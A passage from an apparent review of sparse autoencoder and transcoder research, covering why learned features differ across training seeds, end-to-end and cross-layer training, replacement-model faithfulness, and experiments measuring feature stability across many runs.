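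They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. Part of their evidence is a measure of how much an SAE's decoder directions overlap, which was lowest at the true L0 in the synthetic data. On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 indicated by this measure was also the one at which small groups of features best predicted known concepts. Peng and colleagues found that a feature for the prefix "a" stopped splitting once they raised k, which also fits this account.

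A wrong L0 explains disagreement between sparsity settings better than disagreement between seeds. The feature mixtures it produces depend on correlations in the data, which don't change with the seed, so two runs with the same low L0 could learn the same wrong features. Seeds might still matter because training can get stuck on wrong features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training with an L0 of 2 and gradually raised it to the correct 11, many features stayed wrong. Starting at 20 and lowering it to 11 didn't cause this problem.

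### An encoder that is too simple

Even with the right L0 and the right dictionary, an SAE may return the wrong code, because it uses the same encoder for every activation, whereas sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for each one. Statisticians call this use of a shared encoder amortised inference, because the computation used to train the encoder is spread over every later use. The resulting loss of accuracy is the amortisation gap.

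*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the amortisation gap can't be zero for an ordinary SAE encoder that has to handle every sparse combination of features. The proof assumes at least two active features, more features than dimensions, and restricted isometry, which makes the correct codes recoverable in principle.

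The difficulty comes from overlap between features. Suppose the features are a = (1, 0) and c = (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder row for c is the same as its decoder direction, the activation a gives c a score of 0.6 although c is absent. The encoder can avoid this by using the row (0, 1.25) for c, which gives a score of 0 on a and 1 on c. But with a third feature in the plane, the row for c would have to be perpendicular to two different directions, which is impossible. In a space with more features than dimensions, some interference always remains. A threshold high enough to remove it will also remove features that are present but weak.

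The theorem covers all sparse combinations, but an encoder could do better on the ones that actually occur. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states that the gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for each activation.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic activations with 768 dimensions and about 60 active features. They then froze the dictionaries and solved for each activation's code separately instead of using the encoder's. With 3,072 features, this raised the correlation between learned and true strengths from 0.83 to 0.98 for ReLU SAEs and from 0.86 to 0.95 for TopK. With 12,288 features, the TopK SAEs had learned almost none of the true directions, and the correlation stayed at 0.02 because better codes can't correct a bad dictionary after training.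 Choi and colleagues suspect that bad codes during training help to produce bad dictionaries, since the update to each direction depends on the strengths that the encoder assigns.

### Encoders and decoders that point different ways

The standard loss does not directly tie a feature's encoder row to its decoder direction. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) defines a feature's alignment score as the dot product of the two. In SAEs trained on three language models, the scores formed two clusters, with many features near 1 and a substantial fraction near 0.

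A feature that works alone should score 1. If a single feature with encoder row u and decoder direction d reconstructs an activation x perfectly, then x = (u·x)d. So x is a multiple of d, and substituting that back gives u·d = 1. The argument doesn't hold exactly when many features overlap, but the score did predict which features recur. It had a correlation of 0.65 with a feature's highest cosine similarity to any feature in a second, larger SAE, and of 0.32 with how well a language model could explain the feature.

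Brzozowski and Chung then force every score to equal 1. Training adjusts a free vector v for each feature, and the encoder row is v plus the multiple of the decoder direction d that brings the row's dot product with d to 1. For d = (1, 0) and v = (0.4, 0.3), the row becomes (1, 0.3). The part of the row perpendicular to d remains free and can still reduce interference from other features. An older approach removes that freedom by making the encoder row and decoder direction identical. In their tests, the older approach reconstructed activations less accurately.

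They trained SAEs with and without the constraint on Gemma-2-2B and on Pythia-160M, another small open language model. About 20% of the features in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 features never fired, and the constraint brought this close to zero while improving reconstruction. It also raised the average nearest-match cosine between seeds for SAEs with 65,536 features on Gemma. Some of that gain may come from having fewer dead features, since a feature that never fires is unlikely to have a close match in another seed. That would still be an improvement, but it would be weaker evidence that the features that do fire had become more consistent between seeds.

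### Testing the repairs

If these faults cause the disagreement, fixing them should make runs agree. Nelson and colleagues tried three changes to a TopK SAE. They first used AbsTopK, which keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, so strengths can be negative and one feature can replace two that point in opposite directions. They then added a penalty on overlap, using the squared cosines described above. Finally, they replaced the encoder with a five-step encoder in which each step takes the previous step's code into account.

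They tested the changes on synthetic data with 4,096 random true features and on layer 12 of Pythia-160M. The table shows how well runs with different seeds agreed. Code overlap is the number of features active in both codes divided by the number active in either one. Each row adds a change to the row above.

| SAE | Synthetic: code overlap | Synthetic: mean cosine | Pythia: code overlap | Pythia: mean cosine | Pythia: squared error |
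|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.606 | 0.398 | 0.813 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.487 | 0.935 | 0.631 | 0.873 | 0.177 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.487 | 0.933 | 0.526 | 0.858 | 0.179 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.375 | 0.797 | 0.148 |

On synthetic data, standard TopK SAEs disagreed badly across runs even though there was a correct set of features to find. The full set of changes made the runs nearly identical. A further check showed that the encoder was the weak point. When Nelson and colleagues kept the AbsTopK dictionaries but found the codes with a classical sparse coding algorithm instead of the encoder, the code overlap rose from 0.487 to 0.914.

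The results on Pythia are much less clear. Allowing negative strengths raised the number of shared active features from about 23 to 31 out of 40, but it also slightly raised the error. The overlap penalty then reduced agreement, although it helped on DINOv2. The five-step encoder gave the lowest error and the lowest agreement on both networks. No version beat plain TopK on both error and agreement.

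Nelson and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to the optimiser. Their results also fit the view that the features aren't determined, in which case a lower loss need not bring agreement. But the comparison doesn't cleanly distinguish between these explanations, because the five-step encoder has an additional matrix to learn, which gives two runs more ways to differ.

Choi and colleagues instead removed the encoder. Their method finds the code for each activation by minimising the squared error plus an L1 penalty. Before updating the dictionary, it recalculates the strengths of the chosen features without the penalty to undo the shrinkage. An extra term discourages features that fire together from pointing in nearly the same direction. For a fixed dictionary, every local minimum of the L1 problem is also a global minimum, so the seed can affect the codes only through the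 dictionary.

On synthetic data, the method recovered nearly all the true directions and strengths in all 16 settings, including wide dictionaries with many rare features, where SAEs did poorly. It was then compared with six types of SAE on two image encoders and two small language models. Averaged over 36 configurations, the mean cosine similarity between directions from different seeds was 0.84, and the correlation between strengths was 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of the six SAEs, and 1.9% and 13.3% above the best of the six on each measure. The method therefore made the strengths considerably more consistent, but one existing SAE already had almost equally consistent directions.

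Removing the encoder wasn't enough on its own. On Pythia, with 12,288 features, separate coding without the other two steps left 9,767 features dead, and the mean cosine between seeds was only 0.29. Recalculating the strengths revived the dead features and raised the cosine to 0.84. Shrinkage may therefore seriously damage the dictionary during training, even though it looks like a minor flaw in the L1 penalty. The method also needs more compute to train than a standard SAE, and nobody has shown that it works on models with billions of parameters.

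### Agreement as a goal

Song, Muhamed and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that consistency between training runs should be a main objective in designing SAEs, according to Brzozowski and Chung. The argument is attractive because anyone who uses an SAE to study, monitor or steer a model needs its features to mean the same thing after retraining. Song and colleagues also found, according to Choi and colleagues, that consistency depends strongly on the setting, so a low consistency score for one SAE needn't apply to SAEs in general.

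However, training runs can agree more for reasons unrelated to the data. In 2025, Fel, Lubana and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs, which require each decoder direction to be a weighted average of actual activations, and reported that this made the dictionaries more consistent. Brzozowski and Chung argue that the runs agreed because they all started from the same cluster centres, and that the constraint itself doesn't make separate runs converge. They present their evidence in a companion paper, *Ablating Archetypes*. If they are right, the result shows only that SAEs with the same starting point learn similar features, which isn't evidence that the activations determine those features.

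Duplicate features can also inflate the consistency score, so a dictionary with many copies of a few common features would score very well without being very useful. When Choi and colleagues left out the term that keeps co-active features apart, the mean cosine on Pythia was 0.84, compared with 0.81 for the complete method. But 3,191 of the features were near-copies of others, and the advantage shrank once they removed the copies.

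The main evidence that agreement between seeds indicates correctness comes from synthetic experiments by Choi and colleagues. Across methods and settings, this agreement had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions, and the correlation for strengths was 0.99. The relationship may well be weaker in real networks, where a wrongly set L0 could lead every run to the same mistake.

### The objection that synthetic tests assume their conclusion

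Researchers who generate data as a sparse sum of known directions assume that features exist. Recovering those directions shows that the method works if the assumption is true, but does not show that it is true of a language model. The drop in agreement from synthetic to real activations somewhat supports this objection. For the full method of Nelson and colleagues, the mean cosine fell from 0.999 to 0.797. Choi and colleagues list several possible causes of the drop in their own results, including more concepts, greater differences in how common they are, and concepts that aren't single directions. Nelson and colleagues don't claim to recover the true features of any real network.

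The synthetic tests are more informative when a method fails than when it succeeds. TopK SAEs learned very different features from one another on synthetic data that had a single correct set, so differences between TopK SAEs on a real network can't by themselves show that the network has no correct set. This weakens the most natural argument that features are arbitrary, but it doesn't establish that they aren't.

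A stronger reply would be a prediction about real activations that can be tested without knowing the true features. Peng and colleagues offer several. Their uniqueness theorem also implies that any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features. But the theorem requires every combination of features to occur, and no real dataset contains them all, so it is best read as an idealisation.

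Their second theorem is closer to practice because it covers SAEs that are too small to hold all the features. Under this theorem, an SAE with m features will recover a true feature if that feature's frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common, which the SAE has to leave out. The SAE must also have the right sparsity and come within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, and no feature may always accompany another. A related theorem allows for hierarchies, in which a narrow feature always comes with a broader one.

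The theorem guarantees the recovery of relatively few features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the number of features covered grows only with the square root of m. With a constant of 1, the theorem would cover about 64 features for an SAE with 4,096 features and 362 for one with 131,072. In the experiment described earlier, roughly 3,000 features persisted as SAEs grew wider, far more than this. Peng and colleagues found in simulations that SAEs recover many more features than the theorem guarantees, so the bound is probably loose. Even so, the theorem is only consistent with most of the observed persistence and doesn't explain it.

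The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different data will share the features that are common in both datasets. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of the SAE directions had a match across collections. For comparison, the researchers also matched principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. At most 15% of these matched, and in most comparisons almost none did, so similar data alone don't ensure that a method finds matching directions. But principal components are a weak baseline, because a small change in the data can rotate many of them.

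A third prediction is that a sufficiently wide SAE will contain both broad features and the narrower ones they split into. Peng and colleagues tested this with hierarchies of letter prefixes, places and biological species. For each category, they chose the feature that best identified it and scored that feature on held-out texts. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest in one of the two widest SAEs, which had 65,536 and 131,072 features.

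These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that dictionaries are wholly arbitrary, and they don't depend on synthetic data. But they come only from embedding models. Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as a natural next test, and most of the disagreement between SAEs has been found there.

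## The view that features must be judged by what the network does with them

Two SAEs could learn exactly the same dictionary and still do little to explain the network, because their loss rewards only reconstruction. People who hold the third view see this as the underlying reason that features fail to generalise. Training never requires features to be parts of the network's computation, so there is no reason to expect them to stay the same when the seed, layer or data changes.

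### Directions that vary a lot but matter little

Suppose activations vary along two perpendicular directions, u and v, with a variance of 9 along u and 1 along v, and later layers use only v. An SAE that can represent just one of them has an average squared error of 1 if it keeps u and 9 if it keeps v, so it will keep u and discard the only information the later layers use. A larger SAE can represent both, but its loss still penalises an error along u as much as an equal error along v.

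Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found an example in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. The first principal component (PC1) in that layer, the direction along which activations vary most, is nearly the same as the direction of the very large activations at the first token of each text. At later tokens, its exact value hardly affects the network's predictions. Replacing it with the value from another text changed them by a KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) of only 0.01, roughly the change from a 50–50 prediction to 57–43. The same replacement had a larger effect for each of the next 29 components.

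A standard SAE had a cluster of 593 features that pointed partly away from PC1 and shared no obvious meaning. An SAE trained partly on the network's output had two features in the same region. This is the clearest evidence that training for reconstruction produces features for something the network barely uses, although the cluster made up less than 2% of the standard SAE's roughly 33,000 live features.

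### Training on the network's output

The SAE with two features in that region came from end-to-end training, which Braun and colleagues proposed as an alternative to reconstruction. They insert the SAE's output into the network, run the remaining layers with their weights fixed, and compare the resulting predictions ŷ with the original predictions y. They compared two new losses with the standard one, keeping its L1 penalty:

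End-to-end: KL(ŷ, y) + α(z₁ + … + zₙ)

End-to-end with later layers: KL(ŷ, y) + α(z₁ + … + zₙ) + β/(L − l) · Σₖ ‖x̂ₖ − xₖ‖²

In the last formula, L is the number of layers, l is the SAE's own layer, and the sum runs over the layers after it. The extra term keeps the later activations close to their original values. Without it, the network could reach the same predictions through unusual computations in those layers. Neither loss requires the SAE to reconstruct the activation at its own layer.

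The table compares three SAEs from layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that preserve the network's predictions about equally well.

| Loss | Average active features (L0) | Live features | Increase in the network's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At the same L0, SAEs trained with either new loss raised the network's loss by less than 45% as much as standard SAEs did. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the standard SAE a larger dictionary or twice the data didn't noticeably close the gap. The comparison favours the new SAEs because their training target is close to the measure used to score them. It still shows that much of what a standard SAE represents isn't needed for the network's predictions.

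The end-to-end SAEs also seemed to split some concepts into fewer features. At layer 6, the standard SAE had 75 features in two regions that promote words for starting a new thought, such as "Moreover" and "However". One of these features was active in technical writing and another in baking recipes. The SAE trained with the later-layer term had only 22 features in the same regions. The pattern was reversed in a region mostly devoted to the marker between documents, where that SAE had 48 features and the standard SAE had two.

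The comparison across seeds poses a problem for the third view, because the loss based most directly on what the network does gave the least consistent features. Standard SAEs learned similar features from two seeds, as did SAEs trained with the later-layer term, but SAEs trained only on the output learned quite different ones. The seed also changed the training text in these runs.

This is less surprising given how much freedom the end-to-end loss leaves. Later layers rescale the residual stream before reading it, so an SAE can return activations of the wrong length with little effect on the loss. At layer 6, the end-to-end SAE's reconstructions averaged 31% of the original length at positions after the first token. Activations in every later layer also stayed far from the originals, which suggests that the network was computing its predictions in a different way. Adding a term that rewards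 accurate reconstruction at later layers removes much of this freedom, but Braun and colleagues acknowledge that it may also reward features that matter less to the output.

### From describing activations to describing steps

An end-to-end SAE still describes a single activation. To explain a computation, researchers also need to know how the features at one point produce the features at the next. This is difficult to work out from one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, because the MLP's response to one feature depends on which others are active.

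A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP's step with a sparse one. It has the same equations as an SAE, except that x is the MLP's input and training brings the result ŷ close to the MLP's output y. If some direction of x doesn't affect the MLP's output, features that detect it don't help to predict y, so training doesn't favour them. The improvement is only partial because training measures the error in y by its squared length, and so still prioritises directions that vary a lot in the output, whether or not later layers use them.

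Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For layer ℓ,

z(ℓ) = JumpReLU(U(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) z(1) + D(2→ℓ) z(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) z(ℓ)

Here D(2→ℓ) holds the directions that layer 2's features write into layer ℓ. If every feature may write only to its own layer, only the last term remains, and the result is a set of ordinary per-layer transcoders. Training minimises the sum of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² over all layers, plus the penalty

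λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖d‖ · z)

The sum runs over all features in all layers, where z is a feature's strength and d is all its decoder vectors joined end to end. The tanh function rises almost in proportion to small inputs and levels off at 1, so any strongly active feature adds about λ to the penalty. The penalty therefore comes closer to counting active features than an L1 penalty does.

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter explanations than per-layer transcoders. Networks often strengthen the same information over several layers, and per-layer transcoders need a new feature at each one. In a graph for the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven Copenhagen features in the per-layer version. The cross-layer transcoder represented this chain with features in layer 1 alone.

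### The full replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues build a full replacement model by running the original network with a transcoder in place of its MLPs. At each layer, the transcoder reads the current residual stream, computes its features, and adds ŷ(ℓ) to the stream where the MLP would have added its output. Attention works as usual. The transcoder was trained on the original network's activations, but in the replacement model every layer after the first replacement receives a stream that already contains errors from earlier layers. A small error can push the next layer's input away from the transcoder's training data, which leads to a larger error there.

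Ameisen and colleagues scored the model by how often its most likely next token matched the original network's. For a small research model with 18 layers and a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features, the two agreed on 50% of the test prompts. To exclude trivial cases, they used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Agreement is probably higher on the easy tokens they left out, so it could be quite different on ordinary text. Cross-layer transcoders agreed with the original more often than per-layer ones, and larger transcoders did better than smaller ones.

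It isn't clear how far the result extends. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that the test used short texts like those the transcoder was trained on. They also note that a softer measure, such as KL divergence, could give a different result from top-token agreement.

### The local replacement model

Agreement of 50% is too low to study how the network handled a particular prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues build a second kind of replacement model for each prompt. It copies the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original network's run on that prompt. It also adds an error term at every token and layer, equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's output.

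| | Full replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Any prompt | One prompt |
| MLP outputs | Transcoder's reconstruction | Reconstruction plus a fixed error term |
| Attention patterns | Computed afresh | Copied from the original run |
| Normalisation factors | Computed afresh | Copied from the original run |
| Match with the original | Same top token on 50% of selected prompts, in the 18-layer model | Exact, by construction |

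The exact match is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because a transcoder whose features never fired would also match exactly. The error terms would then contain the whole MLP output. Researchers should judge the transcoder by how much of the prediction they can trace back to the prompt through features without passing through error terms, a share that Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement score. In one pair of example graphs, the score was 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for per-layer ones.

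Freezing attention makes each feature's input a sum of contributions from earlier features, so researchers can draw a graph of which features influenced which. But the graph cannot show why the network attended to a particular token. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks tokens after "(B)", but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year.

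Researchers can also test the local model more strictly than by matching outputs, by making the same small change to it and the original model and comparing how later activations respond. One layer after the change, Ameisen and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the two responses and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The disagreement grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders did slightly worse than smaller ones on this test, although they were better at matching outputs.

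Another test, which involved removing features from the original network one at a time and checking which later features changed, gave a more favourable result. Across 20 prompts, the size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph predicted. Part of this agreement is automatic, since a direct link between two features follows from fixed weights once attention is frozen. Cases where the effect has to pass through other features are more informative.

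### What it costs

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours to train on an H100 GPU. For Gemma 2 9B, they estimate about 3,844 hours with 5 million features and three times as much training data.

The number of matrices in a cross-layer transcoder rises steeply with depth because every layer writes to all later ones. According to Barez and colleagues, a network with L layers needs L encoder matrices and L(L + 1)/2 decoder matrices. That is 230 matrices for 20 layers, compared with 40 for per-layer transcoders of the same width, and 860 for 40 layers, compared with 80.

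The extra matrices may still be worthwhile, since a cross-layer transcoder needs fewer features to do the same job. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer and per-layer transcoders with roughly equal numbers of parameters on GPT-2. The cross-layer versions generally had better replacement scores, but the per-layer ones weren't dramatically worse. Further end-to-end training brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's without improving the replacement score, so closer predictions don't by themselves mean that the features account for more of the computation.

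### Right answers from the wrong mechanism

There is usually more than one way to compute the same result, so a transcoder can predict an MLP's output accurately without working the way the MLP does. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this happening in about the simplest possible case. The network computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

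Most inputs are random and sparse. When Olah trained a transcoder on them, it learned almost exactly these two features for each input. He then made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again in the training data. The network treats p like any other input, but the transcoder learned a special feature for it, which adds

p · ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

to the output. The reason is the sparsity penalty. The correct features need three to be active on p, and the special feature does the job alone. The ordinary features for these inputs shifted so that they no longer fired on p.

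To illustrate the problem, the table sets λ = 1 and b = 2 and gives the first three outputs when only the special feature is active.

| Input | Network's output | Special feature's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 0.9, 1) | (1, 0.9, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The match is perfect on p itself. A small change to the second input should affect only the second output, but it changes all three. In a trained transcoder, other features can take over for inputs further from p, as in the last row, but only as far as they learned to in training. A researcher who looked at this feature would conclude that the network had memorised p, when in fact the transcoder had. Olah found that such features appeared when the product of repetition and sparsity pressure was high enough.

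A possible remedy for the errors in the table is to train the transcoder to respond to small input changes as the network does. The Jacobian matrix lists how much each output changes with each input. At p, for the first three inputs, the network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, whereas the special feature's has ones everywhere. The reconstruction error is zero, but the squared difference between the Jacobians is 6. Olah added a penalty on this difference, estimating it with random directions to save compute, and the special feature disappeared. The ordinary features involved in p remained slightly distorted.

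Olah presents these results as preliminary and doesn't claim the remedy will work on a language model. A transcoder could satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but barely fire. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be the wrong goal if the network uses superposition, because some of its response to small changes is then interference between features.

Olah also separates faithfulness from simplicity. If a transcoder covers a smooth curve with many small features, its account of the network may be accurate but needlessly complicated. In practice it can be hard to tell whether an account is unfaithful or just too complicated. Other researchers have evidence that language models add numbers by placing them on a helix, but Lindsey and colleagues report that transcoders represent addition with features for particular combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table.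 If the network uses the helix to add, the lookup table is a different and more complicated mechanism.

A related doubt applies to networks designed to be easy to interpret. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence that the small circuits extracted from networks with mostly zero weights don't reflect those networks' true computations.

### A reward for skipping steps

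Cross-layer transcoders can also fail in another way, because their features can write directly to later layers. For example, a small network might take four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. Its first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d. Its second layer uses those results to compute whether both pairs differ.

A faithful transcoder needs four features in the first layer, for the two ways in which each pair can differ, and one in the second. When both pairs differ, three of these five are active. But a cross-layer transcoder could use 12 first-layer features, one for each combination of inputs in which at least one pair differs. Each of these features writes the correct results directly into both layers, so only one is active at a time and the second layer needs no features. The penalty depends on the number of active features and not on the size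 of the dictionary, so it favours this lookup table. To a researcher, the network would appear to go from inputs to answer in one step, although cutting the connection between its two layers would break it.

The form of the penalty adds to the problem by favouring features that write to several layers. With c = 1 and leaving out λ, two features of strength 1 that each write a vector of length one to a single layer incur a total penalty of 2 · tanh(1) = 1.52. One feature of the same strength that writes such a vector to both layers incurs only tanh(√2) = 0.89, because the joint length of the two vectors is √2. Adding the lengths separately would raise this only to tanh(2) = 0.96, because tanh levels off, so the shortcut would still be penalised much less. Limiting how far ahead a feature can write would rule out the longest shortcuts, but it would also split up information that does persist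 through many layers.

The shortcut in this example doesn't always give the same answer as the network, so it can't be defended as harmless on that ground. Suppose a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −0.5, a value that never occurs in training. If the first layer computes ReLU(a − b − 1) and ReLU(c − d − 1), and the second subtracts 1 from their sum, the network's answer is 0.5. A lookup feature that outputs a quarter of a − b + c − d whenever that sum exceeds 3 would give 1 on the exact combination, as the network does, but 0.875 here. Even two mechanisms that agree on every possible input can take different steps, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the goal is to predict the network's behaviour or to know how it works, for instance to find out whether a model carries out the intermediate steps of a calculation.

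It is unclear how often this happens in language models. A complete lookup table is feasible for four inputs, but 20 such inputs would have over a million combinations, so large-scale shortcuts are probably confined to common combinations. The Copenhagen graph may be an example. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthen each other over several layers. The cross-layer version leaves this interaction out, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that it would be unfaithful if the network really works that way. But the interaction might be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders. The two kinds of transcoder had broadly similar cosine similarities in the tests that compared responses to small changes, so those tests give little reason to trust one over the other.

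Unfamiliar inputs cause problems even without a shortcut. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capitals, error terms made up almost the entire graph over the scrambled words, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. Transcoders also learn overly specific features. Haiku completed 12 test prompts with the word "during", but no feature was active on all 12, and larger transcoders learned less general features.

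### Predictions for seeds, layers and new data

If the training target is the main problem, features with large effects on the network's output should reappear across seeds more often than features that only improve the reconstruction. This should hold even among features that fire equally often. Firing rate needs to be controlled for because features that fire more often get more training, which alone may make them easier to recover. A feature should also carry over to later layers when those layers still use the same information, and high variance alone should not be enough.

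Features that match the network's mechanism should keep working on new text, because the network's weights have not changed. Features that memorise frequent training inputs should fail first on inputs close to the ones they memorised, where they still fire but give the wrong output. Fine-tuning, however, can change the mechanism, so even a feature that matched it perfectly may then need replacing.

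## Do the important features reappear when training is repeated?

Under all three explanations, two SAEs trained with different seeds can learn different features, so we can't distinguish the explanations by how much the features differ. It is more useful to know which features fail to reappear, how important they are to the network, and which changes in training bring them back.

### Two runs, then nine

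Paulo and Belrose trained their first pair of TopK SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 features and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Under their strict definition of a shared feature, the two SAEs had 42% of their features in common. Two SAEs with 131,072 features, trained on an MLP in the larger Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia with new seeds. On average, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of matching in each new run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would have had no match in any of the eight. So features must differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear. The unmatched share fell slowly as the number of runs grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that reaches zero.

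Feature sharing between runs fell when Paulo and Belrose made the SAEs wider or allowed more active features, and it rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. This is what the non-uniqueness view predicts. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the many local optima of the SAE loss. This explanation is compatible with the view that better training would help, but they conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a universal list of features.

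### Features that almost always or almost never return

With only two runs, researchers can't tell whether an unmatched feature is rare or just unlucky. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. All of them saw the same billion tokens in the same order. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. Dividing the count by 95 gives an estimate of the feature's reappearance probability:

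p = (number of other SAEs with a match) / 95

They call a feature stable if p is at least 0.95 (a match in 91 or more of the other SAEs) and unstable if p is at most 0.05 (a match in four or fewer). The average p was about 0.75. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable, and most of the others were closer to the stable end. A second comparison, apparently of the same setting, gives 45% stable and 8% unstable, so small differences between their figures mean little.

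Stable and unstable features responded to different kinds of text. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write a short explanation of each feature from examples of text on which it fired. Unstable features often responded to spelling, such as words starting with "Tro". Stable features more often responded to phrases or to the function of a word, as with "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. In a test on 100 features, GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy using only the explanations.

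### Removing stable and unstable features

To find out whether the unstable features mattered, Gerasimov and colleagues set the strengths of randomly chosen groups of features to zero. Unstable features fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, and they rarely reach very high strengths. The researchers therefore removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference in frequency.

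Removing many unstable features barely changed the explained variance and raised the network's next-token loss only modestly. Removing far fewer stable features worsened both measures much more.

This only partly supports the view that features should reappear if the network uses them, because the stable features also contributed more to the reconstruction, which is enough on its own to make an SAE learn them.

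A second experiment showed that recurring features can account for most of an SAE's reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief tuning on 2 million tokens, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. An SAE built from the features that reappeared least often did worse than one trained from random weights for equally long. But tuning also moved some of the recurring features towards directions that appear in fewer runs, so those directions must have helped reconstruction to some extent.

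### Sparsity rules and longer training

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared types of SAE in the same layer and at the same width. One of these, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k at once.

| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
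| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

At similar sparsity, SAEs with an L1 penalty were far more stable than TopK SAEs but explained less variance, which Gerasimov and colleagues describe as a trade-off. Poorer reconstruction can't fully explain the stability, because the TopK SAE with 32 active features explained about as much variance as the L1 SAE with 91, yet its unstable share was about nine times as high. JumpReLU explained nearly as much variance as TopK, with about a third of its unstable share.

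Among the TopK SAEs, a larger k improved reconstruction but reduced stability. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAEs learn mixed-up features when k is too low. If so, the runs at k = 32 may have agreed more because they learned the same mixed-up features. The table can't show whether they did, because nobody knows the right features for GPT-2.

As Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at around 8%, while the share of stable features kept rising, but more and more slowly. The plateau is evidence against insufficient training as the main cause of the instability. A better loss or encoder might still reduce the unstable share, since an SAE stuck in a poor local optimum may stay there however long it trains.

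The effect of width depended on the network. In layer 7 of GPT-2, going from 16,384 to 65,536 features lowered the share of unstable features from 8% to 5%. In the same layer of Pythia-160M, that share rose from 6% to 47%.

### Different features in the same subspace

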